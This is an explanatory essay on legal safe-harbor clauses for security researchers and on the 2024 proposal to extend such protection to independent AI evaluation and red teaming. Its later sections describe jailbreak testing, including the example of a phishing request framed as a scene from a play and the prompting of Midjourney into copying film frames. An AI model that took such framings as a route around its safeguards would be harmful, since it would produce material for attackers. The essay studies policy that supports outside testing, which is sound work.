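# Safe-harbor templates from security research as models for protecting AI researchers

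## Why researchers need permission, and where the standard texts came from

In computer security, a safe harbor is an organization's promise not to take legal action against researchers who meet stated conditions. Companies usually publish it in a vulnerability disclosure policy (VDP), which sets rules for testing their systems and reporting flaws. A disclosure program that pays for valid reports is called a bug bounty. The main standard safe-harbor texts come from disclose.io, a volunteer-run project that offers free policy templates, and HackerOne, a company that runs disclosure programs for other organizations. Since 2024, people who test AI models have asked AI developers for the same kind of promise.

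Suppose a security researcher is logged in to her own account at an online shop. She changes a digit in the web address of her invoice, and a stranger's invoice appears. She tries a few more numbers to see whether the flaw is general, then gets past the encryption on the shop's phone app to read how it requests invoices. She is now fairly sure that anyone with an account can read every invoice the shop has issued. Deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave in order to find its flaws is called red teaming. Companies often pay for it, but nobody asked this researcher to do it. If she reports the flaw, the shop can fix it, but its lawyers will also have a written account of what she did.

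### What the shop could claim

The most serious claim is unauthorized access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking statute. Under the CFAA, a person commits a crime if she obtains information from a "protected computer" by deliberately entering it "without authorization" or by going beyond the access she was given. In practice, any computer connected to the internet is protected. A first offense carries up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the offender acted for private financial gain or took information worth more than $5,000.

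Companies can also sue under the same statute, usually by showing a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. "Loss" includes the cost of responding to an offense and assessing the damage, so a company that hires outside investigators could meet the threshold even if the researcher broke nothing.

Permission matters because the offense requires access "without authorization". If the shop has authorized the testing, the claim lacks that element. Authorization is stronger than a promise not to sue, which leaves the access unauthorized and only commits the shop not to act on it.

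The encrypted app raises a different problem. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as software. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, which reproduces the statute, defines circumvention as decrypting, bypassing or disabling such a measure "without the authority of the copyright owner". Here too, permission removes an element of the violation, but only if it comes from the owner. A shop that licensed part of its app from another firm cannot give that firm's permission. If a researcher circumvents a measure without permission, a successful plaintiff can choose statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act. Criminal penalties apply only to willful violations for commercial advantage or private financial gain.

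Congress wrote an exception for security testing into Section 1201, but it covers only testing that the computer's owner or operator has authorized. Our researcher can arguably authorize tests on her own phone, but not on the shop's servers. The exception also does not apply if the test breaks another law, and Congress specifically named the CFAA.

A second, temporary protection comes from the Librarian of Congress, who can exempt classes of works from the ban on circumvention every three years. The current exemptions date from October 2024, when the Librarian adopted the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024). According to the law firm Finnegan, the exempt classes include computer programs when the purpose is good-faith security research. An exemption is a defense only to the ban on the act of circumvention, not to claims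 over distributing a circumvention tool or claims under the CFAA.

The remaining claim, breach of contract, requires no intrusion. Terms of service are the contract a user accepts to use a product. They often incorporate a usage policy, also called an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses. Bans on probing, automated requests and reverse engineering are common, and the researcher accepted the shop's terms when she opened her account. The shop could sue her for breach or, much more cheaply, close the account. Because the shop is a party to the contract, it can give permission through a waiver that exempts research from these restrictions. If its VDP invites testing but its terms of service still ban it, the two documents contradict each other. The current disclose.io clause resolves this by waiving the conflicting terms.

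### How far public law protects her anyway

For years, several federal appeals courts held that a person who used a computer for a purpose its owner had forbidden was exceeding authorized access under the CFAA, so breaking a written rule could be a federal crime as well as a breach of contract. The Supreme Court rejected that reading by six votes to three in *Van Buren v. United States* in June 2021. It held that Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant, did not violate the CFAA when he used valid credentials to search a law enforcement database for license plate information, for personal profit and against department policy.

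The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) explains the test with two folders. A user who is allowed to open Folder Y does not break the law by opening it for a bad reason, but she does break the law if she gets into Folder X, which is closed to her. The Supreme Court called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry".

In footnote 8, the Court declined to decide whether only technological limits can close a gate or whether limits "contained in contracts or policies" can too. The Congressional Research Service sets out several possible readings. Under one, a written rule can create liability if it puts an area entirely off limits. For example, an employee who plays solitaire despite a flat ban on opening the games folder might violate the CFAA, while one who breaks a rule that the computer is for business use would not. The analysis also points to passages in the opinion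 that weigh against this reading because they describe violations as a kind of trespass into computer systems. Under another reading, courts would look mainly at the technology and treat written terms as context. A third possibility is that the footnote preserves earlier decisions that let a company withdraw a user's authorization by sending a cease-and-desist letter.

*Van Buren* therefore only partly helps the researcher. If the shop's terms say customers may use the site "for shopping only", that clause limits purpose, and breaking it should no longer create CFAA liability. The stranger's invoice is a harder case. She could argue that the gate was up because the shop's server sent the invoice without any check. The shop would reply that her account gave her access only to her own invoices.

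In May 2022 the Justice Department revised its instructions for charging CFAA cases, the *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* section of its manual for attorneys. Prosecutors may still charge, for example, a user of a web service who is allowed to access only his own account but enters someone else's. Even a technical barrier that failed to keep the defendant out can help show that he knew access was forbidden.

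Another part of the same policy protects her from a federal charge. Prosecutors should decline a case if the available evidence shows that the defendant did, and intended to do, good-faith security research. The Department of Justice took its definition of such research from a 2021 recommendation by the Register of Copyrights in the Section 1201 proceedings. The person must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw in good faith, must work in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public, and must use the results primarily to promote the security or safety of the class of products or services the computer belongs to, or of their users. Searching for flaws in order to extort the owner does not qualify. In its announcement, the department described this as the first time its policy had directed that good-faith research should not be charged.

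The Department also settled much of what footnote 8 left open, though only for its own prosecutors. They may not bring a case solely because someone broke an access restriction in the terms of service of a website open to the general public. But a contract that bars a person from particular files in all circumstances can still matter, as can a later, explicit withdrawal of permission. If the shop answers the researcher's report with an unambiguous cease-and-desist letter, the Department will treat her as unauthorized once she receives and understands it.

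The policy governs only federal prosecutors, and the Department states that it creates no right that a defendant can enforce in court. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* notes that the policy does not affect civil liability under the CFAA and that it was unclear how much the policy would change the Department's own practice. *DOJ's New CFAA Policy is a Good Start* (2022), from the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, argues that the policy is no substitute for comprehensive reform of the CFAA by Congress or the courts. It adds that the policy does nothing to reduce the risk of civil suits and does not change state anti-hacking laws, some of which are even broader than the CFAA.

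Some countries have gone further and protected researchers by law. In 2023 Belgium introduced conditional protection for researchers whose testing is necessary and proportionate, who have no malicious or fraudulent intent, and who notify both the affected organization and the national cybersecurity authority. They also need that authority's permission before they publish. In the United States the shop can still sue, and the simplest way to change that is for the shop to waive its right.

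### Does legal fear keep flaws unreported?

The best-known figures come from HackerOne (2022), which has a commercial interest in the results. It released early findings from its annual survey of hackers when it launched its standard safe harbor. More than half had found a vulnerability and not reported it. When asked why, 12 percent cited threatening legal language from the organization, and 20 percent said the organization had previously been difficult to work with.

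HackerOne gave no sample size in the announcement and did not make clear whether the percentages refer to all respondents or only to those who had kept a flaw to themselves. Taken at face value, the numbers show that legal threats deter some reports but unhelpful companies deter more. A safe harbor addresses only the legal threats. The survey may also understate the legal deterrent, because HackerOne probably drew its respondents mainly from its own users. Such a sample would have reached people already willing to work with companies and missed those whom the law had put off entirely.

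disclose.io maintains a public archive of legal threats, cease-and-desist letters and prosecutions against good-faith researchers. Its members have also intervened in disputes, including through an open letter responding to claims that Voatz, a mobile voting company, made about researchers who had found vulnerabilities in its app. Such archives show that some researchers meet hostility when they report flaws, but not how often, because nobody records the research that people were too afraid to do or the many reports that companies quietly accepted.

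### From a promise not to sue to an authorization

The early rules for reporting flaws did not address this risk. RFPolicy, a disclosure template that a hacker known as Rain Forest Puppy published in 2000, covered how quickly a vendor should respond but had no authorization clause. The fullest account of what came next is *The Archeology of Safe Harbor* (2026), disclose.io's own history of its wording. Disclose.io has a stake in that history, but the account relies on dated files and archived web pages and gives a confidence rating for each claim.

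The earliest predecessor the project has found is a policy template dated July 23, 2014, from Bugcrowd, a bug bounty company, and CipherLaw, a law firm. The template commits a company to "not pursue or support any legal action related to your research" if the researcher follows the guidelines. It mentions no statute. Such a promise from the shop would have addressed the threat of a lawsuit against the researcher with the invoices, but it would not have settled whether her access was authorized, which is what a prosecutor would ask.

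On March 21, 2018, the file storage company Dropbox declared that it would consider research consistent with its policy to be "authorized" conduct under the CFAA, and pledged not to bring a DMCA action. It also promised that if a third party took legal action against a researcher who had complied with the policy, it would make clear that the researcher had acted with Dropbox's authorization.

Amit Elazari, a legal scholar, had been arguing since at least 2017 that such protection should be the norm rather than a favor from each program. Her template went online eight days after the Dropbox statement and credited both that statement and the Justice Department's 2017 guidance on disclosure programs. She turned one company's policy into a clause that others could copy, and extended the authorization to the DMCA and to state anti-hacking laws such as section 502(c) of the California Penal Code.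 Naming the state laws is useful because the later federal charging policy does not cover them.

Bugcrowd and Elazari launched disclose.io on August 2, 2018, to merge the 2014 framework, the Dropbox language and Elazari's template, all of which the launch page named as sources. The templates, now called dioterms, moved to their own public repository in 2020, and the project placed them in the public domain in April 2021 so that any company can use them without asking. It is less certain who wrote which phrase, because the attributions rest on comparing the texts and their dates, and lawyers drafting separately could have arrived at similar language.

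HackerOne followed on November 16, 2022, with its Gold Standard Safe Harbor, a single short statement that its customers could adopt in place of their own. KAYAK, GitLab and Yahoo were among the first to adopt it. HackerOne said it wanted to spare researchers from having to interpret a different legal text for every program. According to *The Archeology of Safe Harbor*, the announcement does not establish that HackerOne derived its statement from disclose.io's.

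The history presents *Van Buren*, the 2022 charging policy and the European rules as parallel developments, because its sources do not establish that the templates influenced them. The visible borrowing went in the other direction. Elazari credited the Justice Department's guidance, and HackerOne's current definition of good-faith research matches, almost word for word, the one that federal prosecutors took from the Register of Copyrights.

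## How the disclose.io and HackerOne clauses work

The disclose.io clause and HackerOne's Gold Standard are each only a couple of hundred words long, and both address the claims the online shop could bring against the researcher who found its invoices.

### The disclose.io clause, part by part

The standalone version of the clause, *Safe Harbor*, covers "research conducted under this policy", so what it protects depends on the rest of the company's VDP. disclose.io's full policy template tells researchers to test only systems that are in scope, use only accounts they own or have permission to use, and take no more data than they need to prove the flaw.

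The opening part addresses the CFAA claim. The company declares the research authorized under "any applicable anti-hacking laws", which is broad enough to include state and foreign statutes. It also promises not to start or support legal action over "accidental, good-faith violations of this policy". A researcher who follows the rules therefore has permission. If she breaks a rule by mistake, she has only the company's promise not to sue, and a prosecutor could still treat her access as unauthorized. The promise does not cover knowing violations.

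To address Section 1201, the company authorizes the research under anti-circumvention law and promises not to bring a claim against researchers for bypassing technology controls. This permission can cover only works the company owns, not code it licenses from others.

To deal with breach of contract, the company waives "on a limited basis" any terms of service or usage policy that would interfere with security research. The shop could then not sue the researcher for, say, breaking a ban on automated requests. But it has not promised to keep her account open, and many terms of service let a company close an account for almost any reason. Some companies add that promise. Walmart, for example, promises not to suspend or terminate the accounts of researchers who follow its disclosure policy, although it does not explicitly authorize testing.

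The company also describes the research as lawful and "conducted in good faith". This statement is mainly useful as evidence. Federal prosecutors are supposed to decline cases against good-faith researchers, and they would find it awkward to argue bad faith when the supposed victim has said in writing that the research was done in good faith. The statement doesn't address any particular legal claim, and a company cannot make conduct lawful by declaring it so.

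If a third party sues a researcher who complied with the policy, the company will "take steps to make it known" that she complied. The company does not offer to pay for her lawyer or any damages she owes. A researcher who is unsure whether a test is allowed must submit a report before continuing, which may mean reporting a flaw she has not yet confirmed.

### Full and partial safe harbor

disclose.io calls a safe harbor full if it contains four things: authorization under anti-hacking law, an exemption from anti-circumvention law, an exemption from conflicting terms of service, and an acknowledgment of good faith. A policy that lacks any of these but still commits the company not to pursue good-faith researchers offers partial safe harbor. Bugcrowd's 2014 template, with its bare promise not to sue, would count as partial.

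The project's *Framework — Maturity (diostatus)* builds this distinction into a six-level scale. At level 0 a company offers no way to report a flaw. At level 1 it publishes a contact, and at level 2 it has a policy and a reporting channel but offers no legal protection. Level 3 is partial safe harbor and level 4 is full. A company reaches level 5 by adding a public timetable for disclosure, typically 90 days. Older disclose.io pages list five levels because they leave out level 0.

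*Framework — Maturity (diostatus)* describes partial protection as "safe to report" rather than "safe to test". A researcher who has only a promise not to sue can report what she found, but she does not know whether the company wanted her to look. The framework's description of level 4 as "test safely" overstates the protection, since no company can bind prosecutors or other firms.

Level 5 addresses a separate problem, that some programs forbid researchers to publish. Neither standard clause gives researchers a right to publish. In the 2025 talk *Everything Old Is New Again*, the lawyer Kendra Albert argued that confidentiality terms in managed bug bounty programs undermine the bargain behind coordinated disclosure, and that those terms are not always enforceable under contract law.

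### What HackerOne does differently

HackerOne's *Gold Standard Safe Harbor Statement* begins with the definition of good-faith research that federal prosecutors use. A company that adopts the statement declares research meeting that definition "authorized activity" and waives any conflicting terms.

| | disclose.io full clause | HackerOne Gold Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Research covered | Research under the company's policy | Research that meets a written definition of good faith |
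| Compliance with program rules | Required, but no suit over accidental, good-faith violations | A good-faith effort is enough |
| Anti-hacking law | Authorized under any applicable law | Authorized, with no law named |
| Circumvention | Authorized, and no claim | No legal action |
| Terms of service | Limited waiver | Waiver of terms that conflict with the good-faith standard |
| Reporting the researcher | Not mentioned | Company will not report her |
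| Time limit | None stated | Research done while the program is active |
| Suit by a third party | Company will confirm compliance | Company will confirm good-faith research |

HackerOne's text better protects a researcher who misreads a rule, because it requires only that she made a good-faith effort to follow the guidelines. It also includes an express promise not to report her. This matters because a company can seriously harm a researcher without suing her. According to Stanford CIS (2020), a law and technology center, the voting company Voatz reported a student researcher to state authorities in the fall of 2019. Under the disclose.io clause, a company may not "initiate or support legal action", which probably rules out a criminal complaint, though a company could argue otherwise. disclose.io's condensed version of the clause does mention law enforcement.

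The limit to active programs most naturally means that the researcher must do her testing while the program is running. If the shop closes its program in June, her work in May should remain protected, but she has no permission to test in July.

Both texts warn that the company cannot bind third parties. HackerOne's adds that the company cannot authorize research on "third-party infrastructure".

### Who decides what good faith is

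Neither text names anyone to settle a dispute over good faith. In its guidance to customers, HackerOne says a company should not decide alone whether an action was good-faith research. The two sides should try to agree and, if they cannot, look to best practices and standards. Under the same guidance, once safe harbor applies to a piece of research, the company cannot withdraw it because of a later disagreement.

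Companies post the short statement without either rule. A researcher could cite the guidance to show what the statement means, but HackerOne also tells its customers that they are wholly responsible for their own program guidelines. The ban on withdrawal also has an exception for clear evidence of bad faith, since HackerOne reasons that safe harbor never applied in such a case. A company that can decide for itself what counts as bad faith could use this exception to effectively withdraw protection.

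disclose.io's FAQ takes a different line. It describes safe harbor as protecting people who act in good faith "as the recipient defines it", the recipient being the organization that gets the report. Some companies write that power into their policies. GitHub, the software hosting company, reserves "the sole right" to decide whether a violation was accidental or in good faith, and treats contacting it beforehand as a significant factor.

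In a lawsuit, a judge would make the final decision, but the clause's wording would affect the ruling. Under HackerOne's statement, the judge could compare the researcher's conduct with a written definition. If the company has reserved the decision for itself, the court might ask only whether the company used that discretion honestly, which would make it much harder for the researcher to win.

### How companies change the templates

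IBM (2025) uses a definition close to HackerOne's but stricter. Researchers must avoid harming IBM as well as individuals and the public. Under such a rule, a company could argue that an embarrassing publication harms it. Researchers must also notify IBM as soon as possible, use an exploit only as far as needed to confirm a flaw, and stop once they have confirmed it or come across sensitive data. IBM excludes denial-of-service tests, physical testing, phishing and any test that compromises or exfiltrates data.

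Most of these are ordinary program rules, and disclose.io's template has several like them. But IBM defines good faith to include its requirements, and it authorizes research only "if you comply with this policy". A tester who makes an honest mistake may therefore lose her authorization, whereas HackerOne's standard wording would protect her if she had tried to comply.

IBM also requires researchers to wait a reasonable time, "as defined by IBM", before publishing. It recommends waiting at least 30 days after a fix is publicly available, so the 30 days never start if there is no fix. IBM is more generous than either template in one respect, because it declares that good-faith research under its policy is not a data breach. HackerOne suggests only that authorization may help a company distinguish such research from a breach under some privacy laws.

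GitHub also limits what it shares about a researcher with third parties, a protection both standard texts lack. A researcher who tests one company's product often finds a flaw in another company's, and forwarding her report can reveal her name to a company that might sue her. GitHub will not share identifying information with an affected third party unless she agrees in writing. It will share the non-identifying content of her report only after telling her and getting the third party's written commitment not to sue her or contact law enforcement. It warns that a court could still order it to hand over information. The template in Elazari's *The Law and Economics of Bug Bounties*, presented at a 2018 security conference, includes a similar commitment.

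### One test under both texts

Say the researcher writes a script to test the shop's invoice service. The service limits her to a few dozen requests a minute, and she finds a way around this rate limit. The next response contains another customer's name and address. She then notices that the server belongs to a cloud provider.

Under both texts, the shop waives any ban on automated requests in its terms of service. It also gives up its claims over the bypass, as long as its program rules allow this kind of test. If the program rules forbid high-volume requests, the result is less certain. Under the disclose.io clause, the researcher has broken the policy, and she will struggle to call the violation accidental because she got around the limit on purpose. Under HackerOne's statement, she must show a good-faith effort to follow the guidelines. She may be able to do that if the rule was vague,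 but it is unlikely if the rule was clear and she had read it.

Under disclose.io's full template, she must stop testing and report immediately once she sees the customer's record. She stays within the policy if she does, but if she fetches fifty more records to learn how far the flaw extends, she knowingly breaks the rule and loses both the authorization and the promise not to sue. HackerOne's statement contains no rule about personal data, so her protection would depend on the shop's own guidelines and on whether she worked in a way "designed to avoid any harm", which the two sides could dispute. The customers whose data she saw could also have their own claims, which the shop cannot waive.

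Neither template is well drafted for the rented server. disclose.io's scope includes any asset the company owns, operates or maintains, but excludes equipment that no party to the policy owns. The shop operates this server but does not own it, so both provisions apply. HackerOne's exclusion of third-party infrastructure, read literally, would rule out a large share of modern websites. Both templates are most sensibly read as letting the shop permit tests of its own application and data on a rented machine, but not of the provider's underlying systems. The researcher should stop at that boundary, ask the shop, and check whether the provider has a disclosure policy. If the provider sues her anyway, the shop must state that she complied or acted in good faith. Unlike GitHub's text, neither template clearly prevents the shop from giving the provider her name.

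### How binding is the promise?

Standard clauses became popular partly because the terms they replaced were so poor. In *Private Ordering Shaping Cybersecurity Policy*, Elazari (2018) argued that companies and platforms set bug bounty rules on a take-it-or-leave-it basis and often shifted the risk of liability to hackers instead of authorizing their access. After reading hundreds of these terms, she found that programs usually made clear which systems people could test but often neglected the legal side. She cited conflicting documents, including the license of AVG, an antivirus company, which banned reverse engineering and attempts to defeat its protections.

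In a 2017 guest post for the security company Tripwire, she also criticized programs that told hackers to obey "any applicable laws" without granting the access that would make their work legal. disclose.io's clause keeps a similar sentence, but it does less damage there because the company authorizes the research in the same text.

Even with better wording, companies still write the terms. To try to correct this imbalance, students and lawyers working with the Engelberg Center, a law and policy center at New York University, updated disclose.io's template to reflect *Van Buren*. They also drafted a separate agreement that researchers can adapt and propose to a company themselves, though it helps only if the company agrees to it.

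The parts of a safe harbor also differ in legal force. The shop can authorize access without a contract, so its permission covers the researcher even if she never agreed to anything. To enforce the promise not to sue, she would probably have to argue either that she followed the rules and handed over her report in exchange for it, or that she relied on it when she decided to test. Both are ordinary arguments in American contract law, and both are much stronger if she read the policy before she started.

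The Ninth Circuit's *USA v. Sullivan* (2025) is the closest a federal appeals court has come to these questions. In 2016, hackers used stolen credentials to download the names and driver's license numbers of about 600,000 people from storage used by Uber. Uber paid them $100,000 to sign a non-disclosure agreement that recast the intrusion as research under its bug bounty program. Joseph Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, was later convicted of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a felony. He argued on appeal that the agreement had authorized the access after the fact. The court disagreed, holding that authorization is "assessed at the moment of access". In June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to review the case, according to MLex's *Former Uber security officer denied US high court review of conviction* (2026).

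In a footnote, the Ninth Circuit warned that letting companies change authorization retroactively could turn researchers who had permission into offenders, which might deter people from joining bug bounties. That supports HackerOne's rule against withdrawal, at least for CFAA liability. The warning should also make it hard for IBM to treat a researcher's access as unauthorized because she later published too soon, although IBM could still argue that she had forfeited its promise not to sue.

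Under the ruling, a company can decline to sue a researcher who strays out of scope by mistake, but it cannot retroactively authorize her access. *A Court Ruling on Bug Bounties Just Made the Internet Less Safe*, an opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine, objects that this takes away companies' power to manage their own systems. The practical risk is probably smaller than the headline suggests, because the hackers in Sullivan's case were not good-faith researchers and federal charging policy still protects people who are. But the ruling makes it more important for a company to define its scope generously in advance.

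The Ninth Circuit expressly left open whether a bug bounty program can give researchers prior authorization. Full safe harbor depends on programs being able to do so. The opinion gives some reason to think they can, because it relies on an earlier case that treated access "without authorization" as access without permission, and a published invitation to test looks like permission.

Platforms can pressure companies without going to court. Voatz changed its policy on HackerOne's site to say it could not "guarantee safe harbor" to hackers who accessed its live election systems. HackerOne ended the relationship the following month, as reported in CyberScoop's *HackerOne cuts ties with mobile voting firm Voatz*. Voatz blamed a small group of researchers who believed it had reported someone to the FBI, and denied having done so.

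### Adoption and effect

Early adoption was low. A study by Laszka and colleagues, which Elazari cites, found that only 17 of 77 policies on HackerOne's platform in January 2016 contained a promise not to take legal action. In 2018, Elazari wrote for Bugcrowd that around 19 companies had adopted safe-harbor language of the kind she recommended. The two figures do not show a trend, because the first includes policies that only promised not to take legal action.

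HackerOne now turns on the Gold Standard by default for new programs, and a company must contact HackerOne to opt out. HackerOne says most organizations with a disclosure program provide some safe harbor, but gives no count. Large companies' terms still differ widely. Procter & Gamble uses the disclose.io clause almost word for word and Caterpillar has posted HackerOne's statement, while Citigroup tells researchers that its program does not give them permission to hack and that the company waives no rights or claims.

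Governments now ask for this language too. In July 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and partner agencies in Britain, the Netherlands and Japan advised software vendors to assure researchers that good-faith work is authorized under anti-hacking laws. *Policy Pulse* (2026), disclose.io's newsletter, reports that the agencies also told vendors to drop confidentiality terms that permanently bar researchers from disclosing a flaw.

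Nobody appears to have measured whether adopting a safe harbor brings in more reports or reduces legal threats. The evidence that researchers want one is better. Elazari cites a 2015 US government survey of 414 researchers in which 60 percent named the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a vendor. She also cites interviews published in 2018 by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, in which half of the researchers named the CFAA as a primary source of risk. More than half of those had avoided some research because of it.

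Laszka and colleagues found that programs with more detailed rules resolved more bugs. But their result concerned rules on matters such as scope, duplicate reports and disclosure, and well-run companies may be better at both writing rules and fixing bugs. HackerOne probably has the data for a better test. Its customers adopted the Gold Standard at different times, so HackerOne could compare the reports they received before and after adopting it.

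## The 2024 proposal to protect AI evaluation

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a company's chatbot will write phishing emails if she presents the request as a scene from a play. A prompt like this, written to get a model past its safety training or filters, is called a jailbreak. She doesn't break into a server or see anyone else's data, so a safe harbor for security flaws may not cover her. But her first successful prompt violates the company's usage policy, and the company can close her account immediately.

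In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked AI developers to make two promises to researchers. A developer offering a legal safe harbor would not bring legal claims over good-faith AI research, and one offering a technical safe harbor would not suspend researchers' accounts over that research. The paper, which has 23 authors, came out in March 2024 with an open letter to AI companies. Artists, journalists and lawyers were among the first 300 or so people to sign the letter, according to ETCentric's *Researchers Call for Safe Harbor for the Evaluation of AI Tools*. Longpre put the total at about 350 in a later talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*. The International Conference on Machine Learning published a version of the paper, *Position* (2024), in its category for papers that argue for a course of action.

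### The evidence in early 2024

The proposal compared the policies of seven developers. None had a full safe harbor, defined as legal protection for research on model flaws beyond security. (disclose.io uses "full" for a different test.) Four had partial protection. Anthropic and Meta protected only security research, and both reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Cohere had no formal safe harbor, but its usage policy allowed adversarial testing if the tester immediately reported any forbidden output. OpenAI came closest to full protection after it read a draft of the proposal and widened its policy. Google, Inflection and Midjourney were graded as having none, although the paper's text names Google among companies with bug bounties "and even safe harbors".

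Researchers also had trouble predicting what would happen if they broke a rule. Only OpenAI and Anthropic explained in much detail how they enforced their usage policies. No company told users specifically why a prompt had broken the rules, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney appeared to have an appeals process.

The proposal reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended research accounts, Midjourney most often. It omits most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders cannot check whether a company had some other reason for suspending an account.

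The one case they describe is that of Reid Southen, a film concept artist and one of the paper's authors, who was testing whether Midjourney's image generator would reproduce copyrighted films. With careful prompting, it produced images that closely resembled frames from blockbusters, as DailyAI's *Generative AI’s plagiarism problem a legal risk to users* (2024) reported. Midjourney revoked his access and wiped his history, according to his co-author, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. It also warned in its terms that users who tried to violate intellectual property rights could face legal action or a permanent ban. Southen opened two more accounts to finish the work, which became Marcus and Southen's *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem*. Midjourney banned those accounts too and kept the subscription fees.

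The only way to show that a model produces a forbidden output is to get it to produce one. A usage policy with no exception for research therefore prohibits this testing along with abuse. Midjourney, for example, could say that Southen broke its terms by using its product to make infringing images.

The rest of the evidence comes from informal conversations among Longpre, his co-authors and their colleagues. They report that many researchers wait to see how a company treats the first person to test its system. Some choose milder attacks, for example on text instead of images, or share their findings only with close contacts. Much of the research used Meta's Llama models, because researchers can download and run them on their own machines without an account that Meta could close. OpenAI's models were also popular. Many researchers were wary of testing them, although OpenAI often enforced its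 policy loosely.

"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" acknowledges that this sample is skewed. It includes people who had chosen to do safety research but leaves out those who lacked access or were deterred by legal risk, so it cannot show how much research the companies' rules prevented. The people in the sample also stood to benefit from the protection they were asking for.

### The legal safe harbor

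The legal safe harbor builds on the security templates but covers much more. It extends the federal definition of good-faith security research to tests for any behavior that a developer's usage policy forbids. That would cover the phishing study, as well as tests for hate speech or copied film frames. In return, the researcher would follow the developer's vulnerability disclosure policy, including any special rules for the most dangerous exploits.

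The 2024 proposal takes its basic design from a 2022 proposal by Abdo and colleagues to protect research on social media platforms. Protection depends on the researcher's conduct rather than who she is, and nobody has to approve her work in advance. If the developer objects, she has to show afterwards, in court if necessary, that she followed the rules, which someone who sent phishing emails to real victims could not do.

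The most important condition, according to the paper, is that the developer must not have sole discretion to decide whether a researcher acted in good faith. The paper doesn't specify who should decide instead, so a judge would presumably have to settle a serious dispute. A researcher who followed the rules should win, but she would still have to pay for her defense. The abstract refers to "indemnifying" research, which would normally mean covering such costs, but the body describes only a promise not to sue.

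The paper offers little evidence that AI developers were about to sue researchers. Its main example comes from The New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI, where OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's research into its models amounted to hacking. OpenAI was defending itself in that suit, not bringing a claim against an independent tester. The paper's evidence about researchers losing their accounts is much stronger.

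### Why accounts need separate protection

A researcher can use a hosted model, one that runs on the developer's own servers, only as long as the developer lets her. She needs an account to send even one prompt, and unlike posts on many social networks, the model's answers are not public. The developer can end her study without going to court by closing her account, which may also cut off access she needs for unrelated work. Attackers ignore the rules anyway, so strict enforcement can leave them free to exploit flaws that honest researchers are afraid to look for.

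The paper suggests two ways to protect researchers' accounts. In one, the developer lets trusted universities, nonprofits or government bodies decide which researchers get access. Each partner would receive its own keys to the model, authorize its own researchers and answer for any misuse traced to those keys. The University of Michigan had already played a similar role for researchers who wanted Meta's social media data. A developer could undermine this arrangement by choosing very few partners or excluding its critics. To prevent that, the paper proposes that the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a US program that shares computing and other resources with researchers, help choose the partners.

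The other way is for the developer to keep control of access but let suspended researchers appeal. The criteria and outcomes would be public, and ideally someone independent would review each decision.

Appendix C of the paper sketches an appeals process that also requires researchers to register in advance. For example, a university researcher planning the phishing study would first file a form with the developer, giving her name, account key, proof of affiliation, timeline and the forbidden topics she plans to test, in this case phishing.

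Two weeks later, the developer's moderation system flags her account. If she had not registered, the developer could simply suspend her. Because she has, it considers three questions:

- Does she belong to a recognized academic or research institution?
- Do her violations match the topics and dates on her form?
- Is there any evidence that she broke the disclosure policy, for example by publishing a flaw without warning the developer?

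The first and third answers are in her favor. But some of her prompts went beyond phishing emails to the malware they deliver, which her form does not mention. The developer suspends her. She appeals, explaining that the malware prompts were part of the same study. The developer can ask the head of her department whether the university stands by the work. The proposal suggests 30 days as a fair time limit for the process.

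The 2024 proposal says that researchers often need a model to stay the same while they test it. If a researcher loses her account for a month, the developer may have changed or retired the model she was studying by the time she regains access.

Even if all three questions have good answers, the sketch lets a developer that still has concerns suspend her account, provided it gives its reasons to her institution or supervisor. She mainly gets a right to an explanation and an appeal.

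### Impostors and outsiders

An attacker could also claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues reply that under the legal safe harbor this would gain him nothing, because he would have to justify his conduct afterwards and would be unable to. This is convincing for lawsuits, since the developer can still sue anyone who breaks the rules.

The argument is less convincing for accounts, because the attacker gets what he wants as soon as the model answers. According to the proposal, registration and institutions that vouch for their researchers should rule out "the vast majority of malicious actors". That seems plausible for casual abusers. But a person with a stolen university login, or a dishonest member of a real laboratory, could register a study of exactly the material he wants, and his violations would then match the study he registered. A developer could reduce the risk by limiting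 how many forbidden outputs a registered account can produce, or by excluding the most dangerous topics, though both limits would also restrict honest research.

The 2024 proposal argues that the benefits of wider testing outweigh the risk of misuse, but concedes that others may disagree, that it needs to engage more with counterarguments, and that the trade-offs "deserve more empirical analysis". One useful measure would be the rate of abuse among registered accounts compared with ordinary ones.

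Registration also favors researchers with institutional backing. Southen, an independent artist, would probably have failed the first question, so the proposal's best-documented case might have ended the same way under Appendix C. The proposal criticizes existing access programs for favoring researchers with connections to the companies, and it tries to avoid this by recognizing groups such as EleutherAI and Masakhane as well as universities. An independent researcher could ask one of these organizations to act as a sponsor, but under the delegated version the sponsor is responsible for any misuse, so it has a reason to turn away researchers it doesn't know.

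The proposal's legal safe harbor, like the security templates, depends only on how a researcher behaved, but its technical safe harbor, at least as Appendix C sketches it, also depends on where she works. An independent researcher could therefore be fully protected from a lawsuit and still have no way to keep her account.

### The Copyright Office's decision

While the authors were asking companies for voluntary promises, some of them also asked the federal government for an exemption from Section 1201, the ban on bypassing technical access controls. Jonathan Weiss had petitioned for one in 2023 to cover research on bias in generative AI. HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council and a group of academics that included Longpre supported a broader version covering AI "trustworthiness" research. Elazari, whose template helped shape disclose.io's, spoke in favor at the hearing.

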